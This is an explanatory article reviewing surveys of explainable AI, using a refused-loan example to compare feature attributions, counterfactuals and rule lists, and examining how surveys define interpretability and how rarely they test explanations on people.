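# Surveys of explainable AI: what they cover and how little they say about testing explanations on people

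## What is explainable AI, and what does a survey of it do?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on presenting the reasoning, workings or behaviour of an AI model in terms that people can understand. Researchers build methods that produce explanations, design models that people can read directly, and study how explanations affect the people who receive them. Much of this work is also called "interpretable machine learning". Some researchers distinguish the two terms, but *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021), a paper on IBM's software toolkit for explanation, uses them more or less interchangeably, and surveys of XAI usually cover both.

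Machine-learned models need explaining because nobody writes out their rules. A training procedure adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of past cases. A deep neural network can have millions of these numbers, and even its developers cannot follow them from input to output. Such a model is called a black box. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses the term both for models too complicated for any human to comprehend and for models that their owners keep secret. A secret model may be simple. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest. Judging by its documentation, people could understand COMPAS if the company published it. Most XAI research tries to deal with complexity, which publishing a model would not reduce.

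### A refused loan, explained three ways

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to assess loan applications. The network estimates the probability that an applicant will repay from their income, debts, payment record and length of credit history. The bank refuses anyone whose estimate is below a cut-off. Banks already use AI tools to score business borrowers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026).

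*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) shows why a lender might want a black box, and why others might want it explained. On 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe, a neural network had an AUC of 0.792, compared with 0.734 for a logistic regression, a readable model that adds up weighted inputs. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so random guessing would score 0.5. But the network also widened a gap between groups. Its approval rate for a marginalised group was 58% of the rate for other applicants, compared with 67% under the logistic regression.

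Now the bank turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, missed a payment eight months ago and applied for a credit card last year. She asks why. The bank could answer in at least three ways:

- With feature scores. Each input gets a number for its influence on the output, with negative numbers counting towards refusal: missed payment −0.20, income −0.12, length of credit history −0.05, low card debt +0.04. (These figures are invented.) The general name for this is feature attribution.
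- With a counterfactual. Had her income been £45,000 and everything else the same, the bank would have offered the loan.
- With a short rule list. Approve if the applicant has missed no payment in the past 12 months and her accounts are on average more than four years old. Otherwise, approve if her card debt is low and no lender has checked her credit in the past two years. Otherwise, refuse.

The incomes in the counterfactual come from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), whose *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* introduced this kind of explanation to the debate on automated decisions. They wanted it to help a person understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change next time, without any account of the model's internal logic. Several counterfactuals are usually true of the same decision, and the one with the smallest change is not always the most useful.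 Few people can raise their income by half, for example, but they can wait for a missed payment to get older. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest that giving several is often better.

The rules are a simplified version of a set in *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020). The original set correctly predicted whether people applying for credit secured on their homes would repay it in 71% of about 10,000 cases.

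Feature scores and counterfactuals are local explanations because each concerns one output. Another applicant would get different scores. The rule list is a global explanation because it describes how every applicant is treated. This applicant can also look up her own case in it, where her missed payment fails the first rule and her card application fails the second.

The bank could use the same rule list in two ways. It might decide by the rules alone, which would make them an inherently interpretable model, one that people can read without a separate explanation method. Or it might keep its neural network and have an analyst fit the rules to imitate the network's outputs. The rules would then be a post-hoc explanation, produced for an existing model that was not built to be readable. The feature scores and the counterfactual are also post-hoc explanations. As an explanation of the network,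 the list is wrong about her case if her income rises to £45,000. The network then approves her, but the rules still refuse her because they contain no condition about income.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, and plausibility is how reasonable it looks to a person. The rule list is plausible whether or not it is faithful, which is a large part of Rudin's complaint about post-hoc explanation. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the reader cannot tell when. Even an explanation that matches every output might use different inputs from the model. Rudin concludes that organisations should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, and holds that these usually lose little or no accuracy on well-structured data such as credit records.

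In lending, the evidence on that last point is mixed. FICO, the company behind the main US consumer credit score, ran a public contest in explainable machine learning in 2018. Arya and colleagues report that an IBM entry won with two rules of three conditions each. It was 72% accurate, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. Alcarva's network had a clearer lead over the readable model it was compared with, though on a different measure and different data. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) also objects to very short rule lists on practical grounds, because lenders weigh many aspects of a credit history, whereas a handful of rules ignores most of them and ranks applicants poorly. It proposes a richer model that is still readable, with no black box to explain.

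Every explanation involves a model to be explained, a method that produces the explanation, and someone who receives it. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) calls these the explanandum, explanator and explainee. In the example, they are the neural network, the procedure that computes the scores (or finds the counterfactual, or fits the rules), and the applicant. Other people may also receive explanations, and *TED* (Hind, Wei and colleagues, 2018) lists four groups with different needs. Loan officers want grounds for confidence in a recommendation. Applicants want to be told, without industry jargon, whether the bank treated them fairly and what they could change. Regulators want assurance about the process as a whole. Developers want to find faults and will accept much more detail to do so. A table of feature scores that suits a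 developer may be useless to the applicant, so it makes little sense to call an explanation good without saying who it is for.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, observed that researchers mostly relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it" to judge whether an explanation was good. They proposed sorting evaluations into three levels, according to whether people take part and how close their task is to the real one.

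Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations on the intended users doing the real task. For the loan model, the bank's loan officers would decide on applications, some with the explanations and some without, and the researcher would check whether the explanations helped them catch the model's errors or discriminate less. The researcher could also check for appropriate reliance, which means that the officers follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by other people would help with the same task. They also call for shared collections of real tasks, such as a set of lending discrimination cases in which a system's output has to help a lawyer.

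Loan officers are expensive and hard to recruit, so human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task enough for lay participants to do it. A researcher might show volunteers two explanations of the same refusal and ask which is better. In forward simulation, volunteers see an explanation and an application and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change for the applicant to get the loan.

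FICO's contest used a test much like forward simulation. Data scientists who knew the field received explanations without the model's predictions and tried to work out the predictions. Their accuracy made up 70% of an entry's score and their speed 30%. FICO did not disclose the scores, so the winning rules' margin is unknown. The test measured only whether people could anticipate the model. It would take an application-grounded test to find out whether a loan officer using those two rules would make better loans.

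Functionally grounded evaluation involves no participants. The researcher computes a property of the explanation, such as the number of conditions in the rule list or how often the list agrees with the network, as a proxy for its quality. This is quick and cheap, and it needs no approval from an ethics board. But Doshi-Velez and Kim consider these proxies most appropriate once experiments, for instance human-grounded ones, have already validated the class of model or the property in question. They note that both of their examples of functionally grounded work assume somebody has run those experiments. They allow exceptions for methods that are not yet mature and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

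For the bank, this requirement means that a list of four conditions counts as easier to understand than a list of nine only if somebody has shown that people follow shorter lists better. A result about rule lists would not necessarily apply to feature scores. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that is sparse in features with one that is sparse in prototypes (typical past cases).

### From expert systems to data protection law

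The wish for explanations predates today's neural networks. Developers of the medical expert systems of the 1970s, such as Mycin, wrote their programs as explicit rules. They soon found that doctors would not accept a diagnosis without knowing the reasons for it, so they added explanations of how the program had reached it, as van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004) recount in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*. Schwalbe and Finzel credit that paper with the first use of the abbreviation XAI, which referred to a feature of a US Army training game that let a player reviewing a mission click on a simulated soldier and ask about the platoon's behaviour. By then expert systems had lost their popularity, and the neural networks that later replaced them have no chain of rules to display. The term caught on after DARPA, the US military's research agency,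 adopted it. DARPA planned its XAI programme in 2015 and ran the research from 2017 to 2021, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*. Eleven teams built explainable systems, and another studied the psychology of explanation. The programme's managers wanted tests on people from the start. Gunning and Aha wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that what counts is how explanations aid human users, although measuring explainability automatically would be convenient. They planned experiments that compared users given full, partial and no explanations.

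Legal requirements added to the pressure to explain automated decisions. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) describes two US statutes that already oblige lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforced since 25 May 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers disagreed over whether this amounted to a right to explanation, and Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that no legally binding right existed. The EU's Court of Justice took a broader view in February 2025, in a case about an automated credit assessment. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the court held that a company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data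 it used and how, and that handing over the algorithm is not enough. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, October 2026) reported a German ruling that the credit bureau SCHUFA must explain how it weighs each type of data.

Research grew quickly under these influences, and so did the number of surveys. Several of the best-received general surveys date from 2018. Schwalbe and Finzel reviewed more than 70 surveys published up to the beginning of 2021, most of which appeared from 2019 onwards.

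### Four kinds of review

The word "survey" covers several kinds of publication, which can support different conclusions. In a narrative survey, the authors pick the papers they consider important and arrange them by theme. A reader can learn what feature attribution is and which methods produce it, but cannot tell which papers the authors left out or why.

In a systematic review, the authors state their search protocol, including the databases, search terms and years they covered and their rules for keeping or dropping papers, so another team could repeat the search. This also makes counts more meaningful, because a claim that one in ten papers tested its explanations on people depends on how the authors gathered the papers.

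A meta-analysis goes further and combines the numerical results of separate experiments. Researchers first convert each result to a common scale, the effect size. One common version is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If loan officers with explanations judge 15 of 20 applications correctly on average, officers without them judge 14, and the standard deviation is 4, the effect size is (15 − 14) / 4 = 0.25. The researchers then average the effect sizes across experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. This average estimates how much explanations help, which a catalogue of methods can't do, but calculating it requires reasonably comparable experiments on people.

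Finally, some papers are surveys of surveys. Schwalbe and Finzel's is one, and it is also systematic. They searched Google Scholar with combinations of terms, screened the first 300 results of each search by title and the promising ones by abstract, and then followed references to further reviews. They describe more than 50 surveys in detail and merge the categories they found into a single scheme. They list "Meta-Analysis" as a keyword but do not pool effect sizes.

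## Which are the main surveys, and what does each cover?

Schwalbe and Finzel noticed that authors who summarise earlier surveys usually concentrate on the most cited, such as Gilpin, Bau and colleagues' *Explaining Explanations* (2018), Adadi and Berrada's *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (2018) and a long review by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2020). Each of these three surveys is organised around its own question, which largely determines what a reader can learn from it.

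### What does "interpretable" mean?

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), the earliest of the frequently cited surveys, covers few methods. Lipton examined the common claim that linear models, such as logistic regression, are preferable to deep neural networks because they are interpretable, asking what "interpretable" meant in such claims and why anyone wanted the property. The answers in published papers differed and sometimes conflicted, so Lipton concluded that "interpretability" refers to several distinct ideas.

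Lipton's first main chapter covers what researchers hope to gain from interpretability, from trust to fairer decisions. The second covers the properties that supposedly make a model interpretable. Lipton divides these into transparency (how the model works) and post-hoc explanation (what else can be learned from it), and argues that an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton describes no search for papers and considers mainly supervised learning, in which a model learns from cases with known answers. The 32 references include a textbook on causality and a newspaper article about Harvard admissions. The paper is an argument with examples rather than an inventory, but Schwalbe and Finzel call its small taxonomy a base for many later surveys.

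Two 2019 surveys discuss what a good explanation needs. Murdoch and colleagues proposed three requirements, summarised by Schwalbe and Finzel: the model should predict well, the explanation should be faithful to the model, and the information should be relevant to the person receiving it. Murdoch and colleagues illustrate these with a few methods in detail, mostly ones for images. *Machine Learning Interpretability*, a longer survey by Carvalho and colleagues, collects reasons for wanting explanations, desirable properties and metrics, with some examples of each.

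### Finding a method for a problem

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, had a more practical aim. They wanted a researcher with a particular kind of black box, and a particular kind of explanation in mind, to be able to look up suitable methods. They therefore defined four problems, all of which can arise with the bank's loan model:

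- Model explanation: build a readable model that imitates the whole black box, like the rule list that an analyst fits to the network's outputs.
- Outcome explanation: give the reasons for one decision, as the feature scores do.
- Inspection: show some aspect of the model's behaviour, for example with a chart of how the estimated chance of repayment changes with income.
- Transparent design: build a model that is readable from the start, so that the bank decides by the rules themselves.

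Three chapters of background cover cases in which black boxes caused harm, the meaning of interpretability, and formal definitions of the four problems. A chapter on the classification follows, and then Guidotti and colleagues give each problem its own chapter, divided by type of explanation and then by type of black box. Their main table lists 54 methods: 22 for model explanation, 7 for outcome explanation, 13 for inspection and 12 for transparent design. Of these, 40 work only on tabular data such as loan applications. The table shows whether each paper includes example explanations and whether its code and data are public. It has no column for tests on people, and no chapter deals with evaluation, although Guidotti and colleagues say that none of the works they reviewed reports real experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation.

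Gilpin and colleagues considered it "intractable" to review every paper in the area, so they concentrated on deep neural networks. They sorted methods by what is being explained. Some methods explain processing (why a particular input leads to a particular output), which they compare to tracing a program as it runs. Others explain representation (what information the network holds in its layers and units), which they compare to examining a program's internal data structures. A third category contains networks designed to produce their own explanations. The survey covers definitions, methods, earlier reviews and this taxonomy, followed by a short chapter on evaluation, where they suggest suitable tests for each category.

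Gilpin and colleagues also describe a very different way to choose papers. Abdul and colleagues (2018) started from keyword searches, settled on 289 core papers, added the 12,412 papers that cited them, and found nine distinct research communities in the resulting network. Gilpin and colleagues acknowledge that this method turned up related work in psychology and social science that they had missed, which is a substantial omission for a survey of explanations.

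Two surveys from 2021 are also mainly guides to methods. In *Explainable AI*, Linardatos and colleagues sort methods by whether they work on any model, by type of data, by purpose, and by whether the explanation is local or global. They link to code for many of the methods, which is why Schwalbe and Finzel recommend the survey to practitioners. Burkart and Huber cover only supervised learning. They distinguish five approaches to explanation, identify several groups of users and propose ways to assess explanations, according to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025). Burkart and Huber also discuss the quality of the data behind a model, which most surveys leave out.

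### Mapping the whole field

Adadi and Berrada wanted to give researchers and practitioners an entry point to a young and fast-growing field. Their survey covers 381 papers in 23 journal pages. Schwalbe and Finzel rated surveys from 1 to 5 for how much detail they give on each method, and gave this one a 1. Its strength is breadth, since it also covers metrics, research on how people think about explanations, and systems in which people and machines work together.

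Barredo Arrieta and colleagues covered about 400 papers, also in little detail. They presented explainability as one part of developing "responsible AI", along with fairness and accountability. Their survey has two taxonomies, one for inherently transparent models and one for post-hoc methods.

Vilone and Longo (2020) systematically reviewed publications and sorted them by type of contribution into reviews, theories and concepts, methods, and evaluation. Work on evaluation therefore has its own category, which it cannot have in a survey that sorts only methods.

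*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ali, Abuhmed and colleagues, 2023) has a similar plan on a larger scale. It covers 410 articles from January 2016 to October 2022, arranged along four "axes": explaining the data, explaining the model, post-hoc explanation, and assessing the explanations. The early chapters cover previous surveys, terminology and the research questions for each axis, and chapters 6 to 9 cover one axis each. The rest covers how to choose a method, advice for newcomers, users, regulation and applications. The running example is a model that predicts whether someone earns more than 50,000 a year.

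Ali and colleagues write in their abstract that no earlier review had looked at assessment methods, tools, datasets and related aspects. Their own table of previous surveys contradicts this, at least for assessment, because it includes a 2021 review of 206 papers whose main theme is how to evaluate XAI. The table compares their survey with 39 earlier ones on 12 topics. Theirs covers all 12, and no other covers more than seven. Such tables are common because a new survey has to justify itself against so many others, but they are a poor guide to how well the older surveys treat a topic.

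Paterakis and colleagues make the same kind of comparison, with different topics. They object that most surveys deal only with explaining a model's predictions. They propose explaining every stage of a data analysis: the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process, the output, the quality of the model, and the channel through which users receive all this. An AI agent built on a language model would then adapt the explanations to each user. The chapters cover definitions, earlier surveys, the requirements for explanations that suit users, the proposed framework, its taxonomy, and current software. The requirements chapter draws partly on user studies, but no chapter is about evaluating explanations. The work is as much a proposal as a survey, and Paterakis and colleagues themselves write that it does not have the structure of a traditional review. It includes 112 questions that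 users might ask about an analysis.

They are not alone in moving away from catalogues of methods. They cite a manifesto of open problems by Longo and colleagues (2024) for the view that XAI needs the human sciences and research on human-computer interaction as well as AI.

### The surveys side by side

Most of the paper counts below come from Ali and colleagues' table and are rough. The table lists 30 reviewed papers for Lipton, which is close to the length of Lipton's reference list, so some of the counts may be numbers of references. The table's date ranges are even less reliable. It gives 2012 to 2017 for Guidotti and colleagues, whose list of methods goes back to 1994.

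| Survey | Papers covered | Organising idea | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton (2016) | About 30 | What "interpretable" means and why people want it | No chapter |
| Guidotti and colleagues (2018) | About 130 | Four black-box problems | No chapter |
| Gilpin and colleagues (2018) | Mainly deep-network methods | What is being explained | Short chapter |
| Adadi and Berrada (2018) | 381 | Entry point to the field | Metrics are one topic |
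| Murdoch and colleagues (2019) | A few methods in detail | Three requirements | Through the requirements |
| Carvalho and colleagues (2019) | About 140 | Motives, properties and metrics | Metrics are a main theme |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2020) | About 400 | Responsible AI | Not a main theme |
| Vilone and Longo (2020) | About 196 | Four kinds of publication | One of the four |
| Linardatos and colleagues (2021) | About 150 | Methods with code | Not a main theme |
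| Burkart and Huber (2021) | About 210 | Supervised learning | Proposes assessment methods |
| Ali and colleagues (2023) | 410 | Four axes | Own chapter |
| Paterakis and colleagues (2025) | Earlier surveys, user studies and software | Stages of a data analysis | No chapter |

Of the surveys in the table, Vilone and Longo's review is the best source for claims about what most researchers do, because it is systematic. Covering more papers does not in itself make a survey more systematic. Lipton concludes that "interpretability" has several meanings, and supporting that takes only enough papers to show the disagreement.

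### Surveys of one domain or technique

Many surveys cover only one area of application, task or type of explanation. Schwalbe and Finzel describe four examples. Tjoa and Guan (2020) briefly discuss more than 60 methods in medicine. Nunes and Jannach (2017) give a detailed taxonomy of explanations for recommendation systems. Puiutta and Veith (2020) review more than 16 methods for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Samek and colleagues (2019) edited a book of surveys on vision, with separate chapters on techniques such as measuring which parts of an image affect the output. Domain surveys usually follow the same scheme as general surveys on a smaller scale, with a short taxonomy and a collection of methods, but they can be more specific about the task and the user. New ones continue to appear, such as *A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for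 ML/DL-based Software Engineering* (2025), which has three research questions, about the tasks for which explanation has worked, the techniques, and how researchers evaluate them.

### How Schwalbe and Finzel surveyed the surveys

Schwalbe and Finzel were building a single taxonomy, so they first searched for work on taxonomies. After a pilot phase to identify common terms, they used phrases such as "explain AI taxonomy" and "explainable AI taxonomy toolbox guide". The second phrase produced over 300 matches, while a much longer string of terms produced about 20. In a second round, they searched only for "XAI" and "XAI survey", to find surveys whose taxonomies aren't explicitly labeled as such. After screening, each round contributed a similar number of papers. Peer reviewers suggested a few more.

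None of the main search phrases mentions evaluation, experiments or users. Some reviews of those subjects still got in through the broader second round or other papers' references, but the search was not designed to find them. The result is therefore better evidence about taxonomies of methods than about how much has been written on evaluation.

Schwalbe and Finzel chose mostly frequently cited surveys, and others of general interest, to describe in detail. They left out papers that compared only a few methods, for example, and very short ones that the same authors had since expanded. They recorded each survey's length, year, intended audience and citations per year, and sorted the publications into four groups:

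- Conceptual reviews deal with ideas such as taxonomies or metrics and contain few or no example methods. The 12 in this group include Lipton's.
- Broad collections cover methods of many kinds. There are 18, among them the surveys by Gilpin, Adadi, Barredo Arrieta and their co-authors.
- Restricted collections, 29 in all, have a narrower focus, such as medicine, images or counterfactual explanations.
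- Toolboxes are papers about software that offers several explanation methods in one package. Schwalbe and Finzel list seven as examples.

Two of the conceptual reviews are classed as being about evaluation: Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper on three levels of evaluation, and a 2021 review of metrics by Zhou and colleagues. Four more take the perspective of human-computer interaction, including Chromik and Schüßler's (2020) taxonomy for evaluating explanations with human subjects.

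Schwalbe and Finzel's sorting is useful but debatable in places. For example, they place the survey by Guidotti and colleagues among the restricted collections, as one that covers methods that work on any model of tabular data. But its table includes methods that work only on neural networks for images, and a fifth of the entries are inherently interpretable models. Most other authors reasonably treat it as a general survey.

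Schwalbe and Finzel mark each broad collection as suitable for beginners, practitioners or researchers and score its level of detail. These ratings may be the most practical part of their survey for a newcomer. The top score for detail goes to the survey by Murdoch and colleagues and to Molnar's regularly updated book on interpretable machine learning, first published in 2017. The two largest collections from before 2021, by Adadi and Berrada and by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, get the lowest scores.

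### Other surveys of surveys

Vilone and Longo had already reviewed 53 survey articles as part of their 2020 review, about as many as Schwalbe and Finzel describe. Vilone and Longo went further back and included more general topics, so several of the surveys they reviewed are short, very specific, or have no taxonomy to extract. They wrote for researchers, whereas Schwalbe and Finzel also tried to identify which surveys suit beginners and practitioners.

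Saeed and Omlin (2023), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, collected the challenges and future directions proposed in earlier work. They arranged many of these by the stages of developing a machine-learning system. The survey focuses more on what researchers think is missing than on how existing methods work.

*XAIR* (2023), by a team from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg and the company Software AG, has the largest collection of surveys. The team searched Scopus, IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library and other databases for work from 2018 to 2022, combining four terms, such as "explainable artificial intelligence" and "responsible artificial intelligence", with "review" or "survey". They found 1,327 results, cut them to 346 by screening titles, abstracts and keywords, and kept 227 after checking scientific quality.

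About 44% of XAI reviews focus on the design of explanation methods, including general overviews. Another 15% cover uses of XAI in specific cases, and 12% cover methods for particular domains. Requirements and social responsibility account for about 6% each, and human-computer interaction and types of data for about 5% each. The remaining 7% or so have other focuses, including any reviews devoted to evaluation. More than half of the reviews are not tied to any field of application, and health care, at 23%, is by far the most common field among the rest.

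*XAIR* also found that none of the reviews from the start of the period addressed a specific field, but later ones increasingly did. It concluded that the need for generic reviews had been met. Ali and colleagues published a generic review of 410 articles a few months later.

*XAIR* is organised for software developers, by the five steps of requirements, design, implementation, evaluation and deployment. Developers test what they build, so this structure includes a chapter on evaluation, with one part on computed measures and another on evaluation by people. The surveys by Vilone and Longo and by Ali and colleagues are also organised in ways that include evaluation.

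*Tertiary Review on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by a team based mainly at the University of Twente, covers far fewer reviews because it includes only systematic reviews and meta-analyses. The team started with 230 articles, removed 33 duplicates, dropped 146 after reading titles and abstracts, and excluded 11 for quality, which left 40. They found another 27 reviews in the references of those 40 but left them out of the results because they had no time to read them in full.

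The Twente team looked for gaps in research on methods by drawing up grids that match 12 categories of method with seven characteristics, such as the type of input data and the type of model. They marked each combination that the reviews mention, which left 14 empty. An empty cell may be an opportunity for research or a combination that nobody has a use for. None of the seven characteristics concerns how researchers evaluated a method, so the grids can't be used to find gaps in testing. The team also believed that theirs was the first attempt to combine existing literature reviews in a single article, but Vilone and Longo had done so years earlier, as had Schwalbe and Finzel. The review appeared in August 2024, but its search goes only to December 2022.

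These projects count 40, 53, more than 50 and 227 surveys because they use different criteria. The total depends on whether a survey must have a search protocol to be included, and on whether surveys of a single field, such as medical imaging, are included.

### What nearly all of them contain

The general surveys address different questions, but their contents are similar. They define explainability and related terms, give reasons for wanting it, and classify the methods. They usually include something on measuring the quality of explanations, and they end with challenges and future research. The corresponding parts often have different names from one survey to the next.

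Surveys cover measures less regularly than the other elements. Mersha and colleagues, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), leave evaluation out of their list of what XAI surveys usually do, which is to describe terminology, outline a taxonomy, present techniques, look at applications, analyse opportunities and challenges, and propose future directions. Ali and colleagues found that most of the 39 surveys in their table covered research trends, core concepts, concerns about XAI and post-hoc methods. Evaluation came up mainly among the challenges, where many researchers wrote that the field should evaluate explanations more seriously, both with automatic metrics and with people.

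## How do surveys define the problem and the goals of explanation?

The most widely copied definition in XAI comes from Merriam-Webster, which defines "interpret" as to explain or to present in understandable terms. Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as the ability to explain something or to present it "in understandable terms to a human", adding the last three words themselves. Guidotti and colleagues use nearly the same sentence, as do Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, adapts the definition to describe an explanation as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour "in human-understandable terms".

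### One concept or two?

Nauta and colleagues treat interpretability and explainability as the same thing because they were collecting papers and did not want to miss any over a choice of word. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on explanation in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, also equates the two. Miller defines both, following Biran and Cotton, as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision", and separates this from justification, which explains why a decision is a good one. The bank could justify refusing the applicant by showing that people like her often default, without revealing anything about how its network works.

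Barredo Arrieta and colleagues consider it a mistake to use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. They describe interpretability as "a passive characteristic of a model", meaning how much sense it makes to an observer, and explainability as anything the model actively does to clarify its workings. They don't keep to this distinction, since their glossary defines interpretability as an ability to explain. Their more useful contribution is to make the definition of explainable AI depend on an audience, for whom it "produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand". By this definition, the bank's network could be explainable to its developers but not to the applicant.

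Schwalbe and Finzel distinguish four terms, each more demanding than the last. Explicability means that people can inspect a model's properties, and explainability means that they can understand what they find. Interpretability adds an understanding of the model's purpose, and comprehensibility adds interaction, such as being able to correct the model. Publishing the numbers inside the loan network would achieve only explicability.

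Gilpin and colleagues use "interpretability" to describe a property of explanations and contrast it with completeness, which is how accurately an explanation describes the system. A printout of every parameter and operation in a network is perfectly complete, but few people could use it. Gilpin and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge a method across a range of detail, from the simplest description to the fullest.

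Rudin distinguishes between explaining a black box and building an interpretable model. "Explaining", in the usage that Rudin criticises, means fitting a second model that reproduces most of the black box's behaviour. An interpretable model is "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or obeys known facts about the domain. For example, a lender might prevent the estimated chance of repayment from falling as income rises. Rudin thinks no all-purpose definition of interpretability is possible, because different domains need different constraints.

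Rudin would also call approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of "explanations". In Rudin's example, journalists at the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores from COMPAS, the re-arrest tool. Their model depended on race, and they accused COMPAS of the same. But COMPAS might have used only age and criminal history, which correlate with race. In Rudin's terms, the rule list that imitates the bank's network is only a summary of its predictions.

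*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) defines its subject as the "extraction of relevant knowledge about domain relationships contained in data". A lender with this aim would study its network to learn what distinguishes people who repay. Rudin is concerned instead with how the model itself works.

Papers on particular methods seldom define their aims this carefully. For the position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 20 questions about each of 617 XAI papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve. The figure is approximate, since the language model agreed with the researchers on 88% of a sample of 25 answers. They argue that a definition should start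 from the purpose of an explanation, such as debugging or supporting a decision.

### Four problems in symbols

Guidotti and colleagues have the most formal definitions of any general survey. They write a black box as a function b, which takes a list of features x and returns an outcome b(x). In the loan example, x contains the applicant's income, debts, payment record and length of credit history, and b(x) is "approve" or "refuse". D is a set of applications with their outcomes. The letter c stands for a comprehensible predictor, written c_g if people can read the whole of it and c_l if they can follow it only for a particular decision. An "explanator", ε, extracts the explanation from it. In this notation, their four problems become:

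- Model explanation: find a function f such that f(b, D) = c_g, where c_g imitates b and ε_g(c_g) = E, a set of explanations. Here c_g is the rule list running as a program, and E is the text of the rules.
- Outcome explanation: find f such that f(b, D) = c_l, where ε_l(b, c_l, x) = e, an explanation of the decision on x. The predictor c_l could be a weighted sum that imitates the network for similar applicants, and e would be the feature scores.
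- Inspection: find f such that f(b, D) = v, a visual representation of how b behaves, such as a curve of the chance of repayment against income.
- Transparent design: find a learning procedure L_c such that L_c(D) = c. There is no b, because the bank decides with c itself.

The counterfactual explanation from the loan example does not fit this scheme well. It explains an outcome, but the bank could find it by running b on different incomes, without building any c_l.

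The first two problems require c to mimic b, and Guidotti and colleagues measure this with fidelity, which compares c(x) with b(x) just as accuracy compares a prediction with the real outcome. If the rules and the network agree on 900 of 1,000 applications, fidelity is 0.9, whether or not those applicants repaid. Three of the four definitions also require a "human understandable" explanation, but there is no formula for this. Researchers usually measure the size of the model instead, such as the number of rules, which Guidotti and colleagues call a rough approximation. The remaining definition, for inspection, omits the phrase, although the sentence introducing it says that the representation is for understanding the black box.

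The formal definitions have no symbol for the person who receives the explanation. Guidotti and colleagues discuss that person's expertise and available time, and suggest that someone processing a loan, who faces no emergency, might prefer a longer, more exhaustive explanation. But neither factor enters the definitions, so a method could meet every condition expressed as a formula and still produce an explanation that nobody understands.

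### What explanations are for

Lipton points out that scoring a model requires only its predictions and the right answers, so anyone who also asks for interpretability must want something the score doesn't measure. Lipton found five of these aims in published work: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions.

Trust is the least clear of these goals. If it means confidence that a model performs well, accuracy is enough to justify it and interpretability adds nothing. It could also mean feeling at ease with a model, or being willing to hand decisions over to it. That willingness depends on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. If a loan model fails only where loan officers would also fail, the bank loses nothing by relying on it, but a model that fails on cases the officers find easy needs supervision.

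Transferability means that a model still works when circumstances change. One model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If doctors had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, these patients would have lost the treatment that lowered their risk. Causality means using a model to find possible causes that scientists can test, and informativeness means giving a human decision-maker useful information, such as similar past cases.

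Doshi-Velez and Kim reach a similar view through a different argument. They argue that people need explanations when they cannot completely specify what they want. A bank may want a fair model without being able to list every kind of unfairness in advance. Where researchers have formalised a goal, as in some work on fairness and privacy, they can pursue it without interpretability. If explanations serve the goals that nobody can reduce to a formula, a computed measure alone cannot show that the explanations have achieved them.

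Barredo Arrieta and colleagues expand the list to nine goals and match each to its main audiences. They say that almost no two papers agree completely on the goals. They also cite authors who regard trust as the primary aim, but their table lists only nine works under trustworthiness and one under privacy, compared with about 110 under informativeness and 50 under transferability.

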